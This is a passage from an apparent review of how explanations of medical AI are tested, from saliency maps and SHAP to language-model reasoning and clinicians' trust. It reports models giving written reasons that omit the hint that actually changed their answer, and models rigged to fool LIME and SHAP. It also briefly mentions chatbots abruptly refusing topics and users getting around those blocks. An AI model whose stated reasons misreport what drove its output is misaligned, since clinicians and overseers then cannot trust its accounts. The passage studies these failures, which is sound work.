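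Two later papers complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the explanations from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. It highlighted that object, and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a picture of a single object, a good heatmap and a tracing of the edges presumably look much alike, so the original test may have been too harsh on the method.

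Developers are more likely to read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the test for a new image classifier and concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because new weights would produce new speckle. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. The gradient method that Vahid and colleagues used on children with ADHD passes on photographs, but that does not show whether the bright period in their heatmaps affected the network's output.

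### Remove the inputs ranked highest

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that matter, removing those inputs should change the score more than removing others. To test this, developers replace the top-ranked input with a neutral value, run the model again, and continue down the list. They then repeat this with the inputs in random order. The explanation passes if the score falls clearly faster in the explanation's order than in the random order.

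In the depression model with interacting symptoms, the SHAP chart ranks low mood above poor sleep. Removing low mood lowers the score more than removing poor sleep does, so the chart passes this test. The test checks only the ranking, so the chart passes even though neither bar equals the fall in the score when its symptom is removed.

Removal also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If a developer blanks out part of a brain scan, the score may fall because of the blank patch itself rather than what it covers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. Developers remove the top-ranked inputs from all the data, train the model again, and compare it with the original. Krishna and colleagues object that hospitals often need explanations for models they can't access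 and so can't retrain.

A deeper problem with retraining is that it can make a faithful explanation appear to fail. For the model that used only the questionnaire item "feeling down", a chart that puts this item first is faithful. But if the item is removed, a retrained model can use the closely correlated item "feeling hopeless" and predict risks of 0.55 and 0.15 instead of 0.60 and 0.10. Little accuracy is lost, so the chart appears to be wrong. Retraining measures how much information the removed inputs carry that the remaining ones can't replace, so finding out what the original model used requires testing that model.

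*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Part of the reason may be that researchers choose different replacement values and differ on whether to retrain the model, so a paper that reports a removal test should specify both choices.

### Repeat the explanation with small changes

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list instability among the causes of harm from explanations. In their example, a developer generates an approximate SHAP explanation of a credit decision twice, with different random seeds, and gets a different set of important inputs each time. The difference comes from the random sampling, since the person, the model and the decision haven't changed. Taking more samples usually fixes the problem.

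To test whether an explanation is stable, developers can explain one patient's score 100 times, using a new random seed each time, and check that the same inputs rank highest in nearly every run. They can then change the record slightly, for example from six missed school days to seven, and check that the explanation chart changes about as little as the score. A sudden change in the chart is a fault only if the model's behaviour did not change suddenly at the same point. Developers choose the pass mark themselves, so they should set it before they see the results.

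An explanation can easily be stable if it does not depend on the model. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, so they were uninformative about what the model had learned, despite being very stable.

Some instability is unavoidable when a model's inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concludes that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. The argument relies on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the many different models that predict almost equally well. One training run may produce a model that relies more on "feeling down", and the next a model that relies more on "feeling hopeless". A faithful ranking has to put a different item first each time. A ranking that stays the same is wrong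 about one of the models unless it ties the two items, which makes it incomplete.

The core proof takes four lines, and a proof-checking program has verified it. For gradient boosting, the type of model that Crowley and colleagues used in Wales, the preprint also derives how unequal the attributions of two such inputs can be:

ratio = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the inputs. (The preprint also offers a version of the formula with a correction based on experiments.) For the two questionnaire items, ρ is 0.8, which gives a ratio of about 2.8, so one symptom could look almost three times as important as the other because of chance in training. A chart of the model now in use can still be correct. But a clinic that retrains its model every year might find a new symptom at the top of the chart while the predictions stay almost the same, and researchers would be unwise to treat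 that change as a discovery about depression.

### Compare several methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They paid little attention to the numbers themselves, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They looked at which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, of which the simplest is

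feature agreement = (inputs that appear in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions count an input only if it also has the same position in both lists, the same sign, or both.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several of the people. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over regions of the image, while the correlation over pixels was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

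Feature agreement was higher for the defendants, partly because of how it was measured. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists share at least three inputs, so the measure could not fall below 0.6.

Explanation methods can disagree even when all of them are faithful to the model. For the patient who had missed 20 days of school, the gradient was zero and Integrated Gradients gave 0.30, and both were correct because the two methods measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods are closely related. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently in these experiments, which is expected because SmoothGrad is an average of gradients. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree. This might produce models that really are easier to explain, but developers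 who train for agreement can no longer use agreement as an independent check.

A disagreement between charts is useful if it leads a developer to check the settings, or the model itself, for the cause. Few people seem to do this. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting charts to 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers and asked which chart in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

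Methods can also agree because someone has designed the model to produce misleading explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model's owner can do this with LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records. A dishonest developer can add a component that detects these records and scores them with a harmless rule, while scoring real patients with a biased one. A clinic's model could then depend on postcode while both charts pointed to sleep and mood. A clinic that suspects this could compare the scores of real patients who differ only in postcode.

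### Plant a known shortcut

Developers usually don't know what a model has learned, so they can't check whether an explanation of it is correct. They can create a test with a known answer by planting a *shortcut*, a pattern in the training data that predicts the correct label but has nothing to do with the illness.

Real models readily learn shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reported the same kind of fault in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. If the chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 come from one hospital and the rest from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital.

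Adebayo and colleagues planted their shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which doctors use to estimate the age of a child's bones, they stamped a hospital's tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They trained a network on these images, then tested whether it relied on the tag by adding the tag to images the network had placed in other groups. If the network moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group, they counted it as relying on the tag. A normal model had to score below 10% on the same test for every planted shortcut. They repeated the process with a pattern of stripes and with a blurred background.

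The correct heatmap for a model that relies on the tag highlights the tag and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each method's heatmaps resembled this ideal. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They scored tagged images in a model that relied on the tag and in one that ignored it:

| Method | Hands: relies | Hands: ignores | Knees: relies | Knees: ignores | Dogs: relies | Dogs: ignores |
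|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but many highlighted it almost as strongly when the model did not use it. For the dogs, plain gradients were closer to the ideal in the model that did not use the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the model relied on it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

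All of this assumes the developer examines images that contain the tag. A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal models on such images. For the hands, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps differed. The paper nevertheless concludes that the methods don't reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. That is probably right in practice, because a developer has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between two heatmaps wouldn't point to a missing tag anyway.

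They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. When participants were warned about possible shortcuts, only one type of explanation, TCAV, led them to reject it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, so someone must already suspect the tag.

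*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation detects an unknown shortcut, and argues that some types may succeed. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say their results may not apply to data such as time series. The EEG classifiers that recognised individual children used a shortcut spread across the whole recording, which is more like the blur than the tag.

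The adolescent clinic could run a version of this test on its own software. Its developers would copy the training data, add a fake letterhead to the notes of patients with depression, train a model on the altered copy, and see whether LIME lists the letterhead. They would then run LIME on the same altered notes with a model trained on the original data. LIME passes if it lists the letterhead for the first model but not for the second. A pass would give some confidence that LIME can reveal shortcuts based on visible words, but hardly any that it can reveal one based on a clinician's writing style.

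### When doctors supply the answer key

Medical researchers often evaluate explanations by comparing them with experts' judgement. Benchmarks for chest X-rays commonly score a heatmap by its overlap with the area a radiologist has outlined. This score measures how plausible the heatmap is to a radiologist. If a network relies on a hospital tag in the image, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tag and score close to zero, while a misleading one that highlights the lung will score well. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score whether the heatmap or the network is at fault.

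Experts' markings are a better standard for judging highlights when the highlights are what the user is meant to receive. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, studied a system that watches videos of robotic prostate surgery, rates the surgeon's stitching, and highlights the frames that matter most to the rating. Raters who had practised until their markings overlapped by 80% independently marked the moments that showed poor technique, such as repeated attempts to grasp the needle. On average they marked about 30% of a clip, so highlights placed at random would match their markings about 30% of the time.

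The system's highlights often matched the raters' markings, but more closely for some groups of surgeons than for others. When Kiyasseh and colleagues also trained the system on those markings, the match improved, the gap between groups narrowed, and the skill ratings became more accurate across hospitals. A surgeon in training wants to know which moment went wrong, and experts are the right judges of that. But a regulator who wanted to know why the system gave a low rating would still need to remove the highlighted frames and see whether the rating changed.

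### A proven limit on SHAP and Integrated Gradients

An exact SHAP chart can pass every one of these tests and still be unable to answer a simple question, such as whether more sleep would raise or lower the patient's score. Suppose two models predict depression from hours of sleep alone:

| Hours of sleep | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
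| Risk in model B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The patient sleeps seven hours, and the comparison group consists of one person who sleeps four hours and one who sleeps ten. Both models give the patient a risk of 0.40 and the comparison group an average of 0.30, so SHAP assigns sleep +0.10 in both. But an extra hour of sleep raises the patient's risk to 0.45 in model A and lowers it to 0.35 in model B, and no one could tell from the chart which model the clinic has.

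Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The numbers must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline, and when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's number must depend on that input's effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses such numbers to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the patient, for example rising or falling. Whatever rule they use,

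specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates for the two kinds of model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave in many different ways on inputs unlike the patient's, as neural networks are, and a comparison group that includes people unlike the patient. It judges a rule by its worst case over all such models. Real networks might never come close to that worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard datasets. They trained 10 networks on each, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range for 20 test cases, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the inputs the network was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and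 LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that its bars measure the distance from an average and were never meant to predict the effect of a change. The theorem is an objection to a common way of reading the chart, not to the arithmetic. To find the effect of changing an input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of that input. For the fifteen-year-old, a developer would enter six, seven and eight hours of sleep and compare the scores. It is still difficult to choose values that could occur together in a real patient.

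### Ghassemi's objection and the replies

Suppose a heatmap passes every test and correctly marks the part of the image that drove the output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that it still shows only which part mattered and leaves the reader to supply the reason. The radiologist with the highlighted kidney will naturally assume that the network responded to the organ, and nothing in the heatmap would show her if the network had responded to something else in that area.

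Even software that located the important pixels perfectly would not show why they matter, so this objection is separate from the complaint that explanations are unfaithful. The reader supplies her own reason, and she tends to choose a good one, so the model gets credit for her reasoning. The named inputs of a health record weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a bar labelled "delivered oxygen" still leaves the reader to work out why oxygen should raise the risk.

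Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring offer the fullest reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and may fail to detect shortcuts, but argue that they can still be useful, just as simplified scientific models are useful although literally false. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match the mental process behind their judgement, and Hatherley et al. see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

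Comparing a model's explanation to a colleague's is less helpful than it seems, because a psychiatrist can ask a colleague what would change his mind and learn over the years when his reasons are worth listening to. She can do neither with a bar chart explaining a model's prediction unless someone has tested it. People also explain themselves badly, which is a reason to check their explanations too.

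Hatherley and colleagues' stronger argument is that explanations can provide what they call functional understanding. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this is better placed to decide how much weight to give the output, even if she doesn't know how the model computes it. But this benefit depends on the explanation method. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were poor guides to how the output would change. Letting the doctor alter the inputs and watch the score would provide functional understanding more directly, without requiring her to trust a second program. Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that heatmaps can improve radiologists' accuracy, which supports using heatmaps for that task whether or not they are faithful to the model.

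In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their reason is much the same as Rudin's, and they would put the effort into verifying outputs instead. But a developer has much better reason to use an explanation that has passed a test with a planted shortcut than one nobody has checked, even though the faithfulness of both is, strictly, unknown.

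### Which uses survive

Debugging is the strongest case for using explanation tools, and even Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for it. A developer can treat each chart as a hypothesis and test it by changing the relevant input and rerunning the model, so a false lead takes her about an hour to rule out. But charts that show no sign of a shortcut don't prove that the model has none, because the heatmaps that missed the blurred background showed no sign of one either.

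A clinician can use a chart of input importance as a prompt to check the patient's record, because a wrong entry is wrong whether or not the chart reflects how the model works. She can also discount a score that seems to rest on an input she knows to be misleading, but she should first have the model run without that input. The score may barely change, because the chart may have overstated the input's importance.

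Using explanations to justify a decision to a family has the least support. Hatherley and colleagues think explanations can help clinicians do this if the hospital also provides information about how developers designed and tested the system. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a reason that did not produce a decision is an unreliable guide to action, because removing the reason may not change the decision. Parents who are told that poor sleep put their son in the high-risk group will reasonably expect better sleep to take him out of it. In the additive depression model it would not, because low mood alone keeps the patient above the clinic's cut-off.

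## Judging explanations written by language models

A clinic with no good chart to show the parents could ask a language model for a written explanation instead. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a case described in ordinary text and return a diagnosis with reasons in the words a psychiatrist would use. These reasons are much easier to read than a SHAP chart and more convincing, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

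### How a model writes a reason

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Both the answer and the reason come out of this process, in one of two orders. If x is the case, y the answer and r the reason, the model draws them from these probabilities:

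answer first: y from p(y | x), then r from p(r | x, y)

reason first: r from p(r | x), then y from p(y | x, r)

If a language model gives its answer before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the answer. The model generates text that is likely to follow that case and that answer, so if it had picked another diagnosis, it would have generated a reason for that one. Giving the reason first is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes from other free-text explanations. In this order the reason can influence the answer, because the model calculates the answer from text that includes the reason. But that text also includes the whole case, so the answer may depend directly on the case and hardly at all on the reason.

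In either order, the model writes its reason without consulting a log of its own calculations, whereas MYCIN consulted one when a physician asked which rules it had used. Each token results from billions of arithmetic operations, and the written reason describes none of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) add in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers train models to produce text that resembles logical, stepwise reasoning. Users often don't see even that text. Some products show only a label such as "analysing" or a summary by a smaller model, so a clinician may be reading a paraphrase of the original model's output.

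### Three tests on an invented case

Researchers test a written reason by changing something and running the model again. The following case is invented, and so are the model's responses.

A 26-year-old man has had three weeks of low mood, early waking and loss of interest. Two years ago he slept three hours a night for nine days without feeling tired, talked too fast for anyone to follow, and spent his savings on a business that did not exist. He takes no drugs. A language model has to choose among major depression, bipolar disorder, adjustment disorder and schizophrenia. It answers bipolar disorder, because the episode two years ago was mania.

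One test is to change the decisive fact. A developer replaces the episode with nine days in bed with flu, which makes major depression the best answer. There are four possible results:

| | Answer changes to major depression | Answer stays at bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Reason no longer mentions mania | Answer and reason both depended on the episode | The change affected the reason but not the answer |
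| Reason still describes mania | The change affected the answer but not the reason | The change affected neither |

A faithful reason would produce only the first result, but that result doesn't prove the reason is faithful, since the same fact could affect the answer and the reason separately. The developer should run each version several times, because models usually generate tokens partly at random. She should also try a change that should make no difference, such as moving the man to another town.

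Another test adds a biasing hint, for instance that the man's family doctor suspects major depression. If the answer changes to major depression and the explanation lists low mood and early waking but not the doctor's opinion, it has left out what changed the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the omission isn't evidence of a problem. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features could steer a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

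With reason-first models, the developer can also alter the reasoning. She might cut it off after the first sentence, or change "nine days" to "one day", and let the model finish from there. If the answer changes, the written reasoning influenced it. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the part she altered. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the original case is still in the text and the model should rely on the original facts. She can't run this test on commercial models that keep their reasoning hidden.

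### Results on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to three commercial models. In one experiment they added a line to each question that named one of the options as correct. When the line named a wrong option, the results were:

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint in the explanation |
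|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The hint was crude, and Afolabi and colleagues grant that models trained to follow instructions may well comply with it. They counted mentions of the hint with a program that searched for certain phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. Even so, two of the models gave medical justifications for wrong answers without mentioning the hint that had changed their answers. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but Claude followed it about as often as the others. A subtler cue, three worked examples in which option B was always correct, had almost no effect on the answers.

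Their other experiment is weaker evidence. The models had to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that the stated reasons often did not determine the answers. (*A rubric landscape* describes this as removing steps of the reasoning, but the missing words were facts in the question.) But the answer should rarely change in a well-written case, where several facts support the same conclusion. If the invented patient had not spent his savings, his sleepless nights and rapid speech would still indicate mania. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound.

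They also report that when a quotation was removed, wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong. For ChatGPT, the first rate is based on the eight questions it had got wrong. Overall accuracy still fell slightly in all three models.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a more systematic version of the changed-fact test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured how much each concept in a medical question affected the answer and compared that with how often the explanations mentioned the concept. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the highest faithfulness score, 0.50, but with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. In one example close to psychiatry, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A psychiatrist reading them could not have known that the answer depended on a mental state examination,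 which may have been done poorly.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these tests in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They swapped ages and sexes, negated findings and reversed degrees of severity. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", but the model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

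Averaged over the 11 models whose reasoning was visible, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The problem was the reasoning, which still described the patient as they were before the edit. For the 72.9% figure, reasoning counted as changed only if it contained the new word. When another language model judged the meaning instead, the figure was 74.3%.

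A low rate is not necessarily good. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but answered only 24% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and often changed its answer when the question changed.

Xu, Gao and colleagues also tampered with the reasoning itself, and accuracy stayed about the same. The same happened when they asked for an answer with no reasoning. So the models didn't need the reasoning for these questions, many of which probably test recall. Reasoning may matter more for a long and contradictory psychiatric history. The 11 models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial models they tested.

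Clinicians can't rely on a model's stated reasons just because its answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deleted text from clinical questions and recorded whether the answer changed. It warns that a model may answer correctly while citing concepts that do not govern its answer, and it rejects consistency as a sign of faithfulness.

All of this evidence comes from general medicine, and comparable tests on psychiatric cases are hard to find. The closest mental health study, *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identify symptoms in social media posts and explain their choices. The study set out to measure the "faithfulness" of the explanations, but it used the word for agreement with clinical reasoning, which is a form of plausibility.

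### Who defers to written reasons

Lack and colleagues argue that reasoning text encourages people to defer to a model even when they shouldn't. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem to think. People defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do, which computers' reputation for precision encourages them to believe. Lack and colleagues cite clinicians in a study of paediatric care who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They want developers to keep chain-of-thought as an internal technique and users to stop asking models for their reasons.

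Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Its statement that lay people follow wrong advice more than experienced physicians do comes from a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Xu, Hu and colleagues showed 623 lay people photographs of skin and asked whether each was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the prediction of an image classifier, which was right on exactly 10 of them. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written reason. The language model GPT-4V had written the reasons, but it had not made the predictions. Its job was to justify another model's output,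 so its text could not be a record of how the classifier had reached it. Accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | When the prediction was right | When the prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. For one harmless but irregular mole, GPT-4V supported the classifier's wrong answer by writing that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a textbook sign of melanoma. If these effects held for other classifiers, written reasons would help more than a prediction alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold is low, but right predictions help different people from those misled by wrong ones.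 Xu, Hu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph with no list of options. Without help, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Wrong predictions hardly lowered it, and the preprint describes the physicians as resilient, but a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it without becoming less accurate. The lay people were right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

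A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. A larger proportion of students than physicians were right only on photographs that the classifier also got right. This supports the idea that expertise protects people from the classifier's errors, though the difference was modest (p = 0.037). The protection also seems to depend on timing, because the proportion of physicians who were never right when the classifier was wrong rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the written reason before making their own diagnosis.

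Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. In the preprint, their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with a written reason, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The lead author, whom Zewe quotes, says clinicians and lay people differ because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's explanation against it, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This is sensible and would also explain why timing mattered, but the experiments did not test it directly. The lead author's account suggests that psychiatrists should be most careful with written reasons about conditions they rarely see.

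### A proposal from mental health care

People in distress also turn to chatbots with no clinician involved. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that these users need a higher standard of explanation than others, because severe distress makes it harder to weigh new information and easier to take it as an instruction. They cite a woman who stopped her medication after a chatbot told her that she did not have schizophrenia. They don't think that showing users the model's reasoning would help, since extra information may only make an answer look more authoritative. They propose *reflective interpretability*, in which a person can make sense of how a response came about, knows the limits of the support on offer, and has help in judging what the response means for her own life. To achieve this, they borrow a practice from each of four fields:

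- *Psychotherapy:* Therapists begin by explaining their role and its limits. When a conversation turns to mental health, a chatbot would say what it was trained on and what it can't help with, then ask what support the person wants.
- *Crisis work:* Some people who have repeated crises write an advance directive about how they want others to treat them. A chatbot would ask about a person's warning signs and trusted friends, and suggest contacting those friends when the signs appear.
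- *Psychiatry:* Psychiatrists adjust the dose of a drug according to how the patient responds. A chatbot would show how the same conversation might go under different types of therapy and let the person choose.
- *Care authorisation:* Patients in many health systems can appeal if an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Chatbot users would be able to report a harmful response to a team that investigates it and tells them why it happened.

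Most of this concerns the terms of the support, so a chatbot could deliver it without a faithful account of its calculations. The appeal process is different because investigators could tell someone why a response happened only if they had a reliable way to find out, and the model's own explanation would not be reliable. The labels for types of therapy need similar care. A chatbot's statement that it is using cognitive behavioural therapy describes the style of its reply, which may have little to do with what produced the content.

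Pendse and colleagues see tensions in their own proposal. Many people use chatbots because they can start immediately and on their own terms. Questions about friends and warning signs could overwhelm them or make them feel watched, and some already disguise personal details because they worry about privacy. Each extra step may also drive away people who have no other support. Pendse and colleagues also note that opacity sometimes protects patients. But leaving limits unexplained causes problems too. In studies they cite, users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to discuss a topic, and some found ways around the block.

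They propose keeping the additions light and optional, and measuring whether people feel more in control of their care without becoming less willing to use it. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and an optional safeguard may well miss the people who need it most. For example, someone who is becoming psychotic may see no reason to write down warning signs.

### Asking for sources instead

A psychiatrist can ask a language model for its sources instead of its reasons. Suppose the model recommends an antidepressant alone for the man in the invented case and cites a guideline on major depression. She can look up the guideline, check whether it says what the model claims, and see that it doesn't apply to a man who has had a manic episode, because it covers a different disorder. If she asks for reasons, she may get a fluent paragraph about low mood and early waking, but she would have to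 run the tests described above to check whether those symptoms produced the recommendation.

A citation, like a stated reason, may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may have chosen the drug first and found the guideline afterwards. This matters less for a citation, because it is a claim about the guideline, which the clinician can check, and not about the model. She should also ask for the exact words in the patient's record that support the diagnosis, as Afolabi and colleagues required of their models. Simple software can confirm that those words are in the record. Neither check will show her what the model overlooked, so she still has to read the record.

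Sources only help readers who open them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to its sources. They also cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations made people trust a chatbot's answers more, even when the citations were random. Neither result is about clinicians, who may check more often because they are responsible for the decision. But references that nobody opens, like written reasons, can make an answer seem more transparent than it is.

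## Measuring trust and appropriate reliance

The random citations that raised people's trust in a chatbot gave them no information about whether its answers were right, but a trust questionnaire would still have recorded an improvement. To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers also need to know how often the system was right, and whether people followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

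### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Trust questionnaires usually ask people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". Suppose two psychiatrists both answer 4 out of 5, but one's model is correct for 90% of her patients and the other's is correct for 60% of his. The second psychiatrist has much less reason to trust his model, but the scores don't show this.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a case of misplaced trust in AI that helped participants mark arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. On average, participants rated their trust at 7.3 for an opaque version of the AI, 8.8 for a version with explanations, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One participant wrote that the AI had "95% correctly marked" the events, but that participant's own results were subpar. The researchers could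 tell that the trust was misplaced only because they also measured performance.

Ratings of the explanations are no better as a check. The six radiology experts in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found a model's explanations helpful because they covered the features radiologists use, but they also tended to over-rely on the model when it gave explanations. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of people reading heart tracings, the rated quality of the explanations correlated at 0.71 with trust at the end of the session. People who like the explanations will probably also report trusting the system, so a study that collects both ratings has less evidence than it seems to.

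Reported reliance is also a weak guide to what people do. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence for their decisions tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more.

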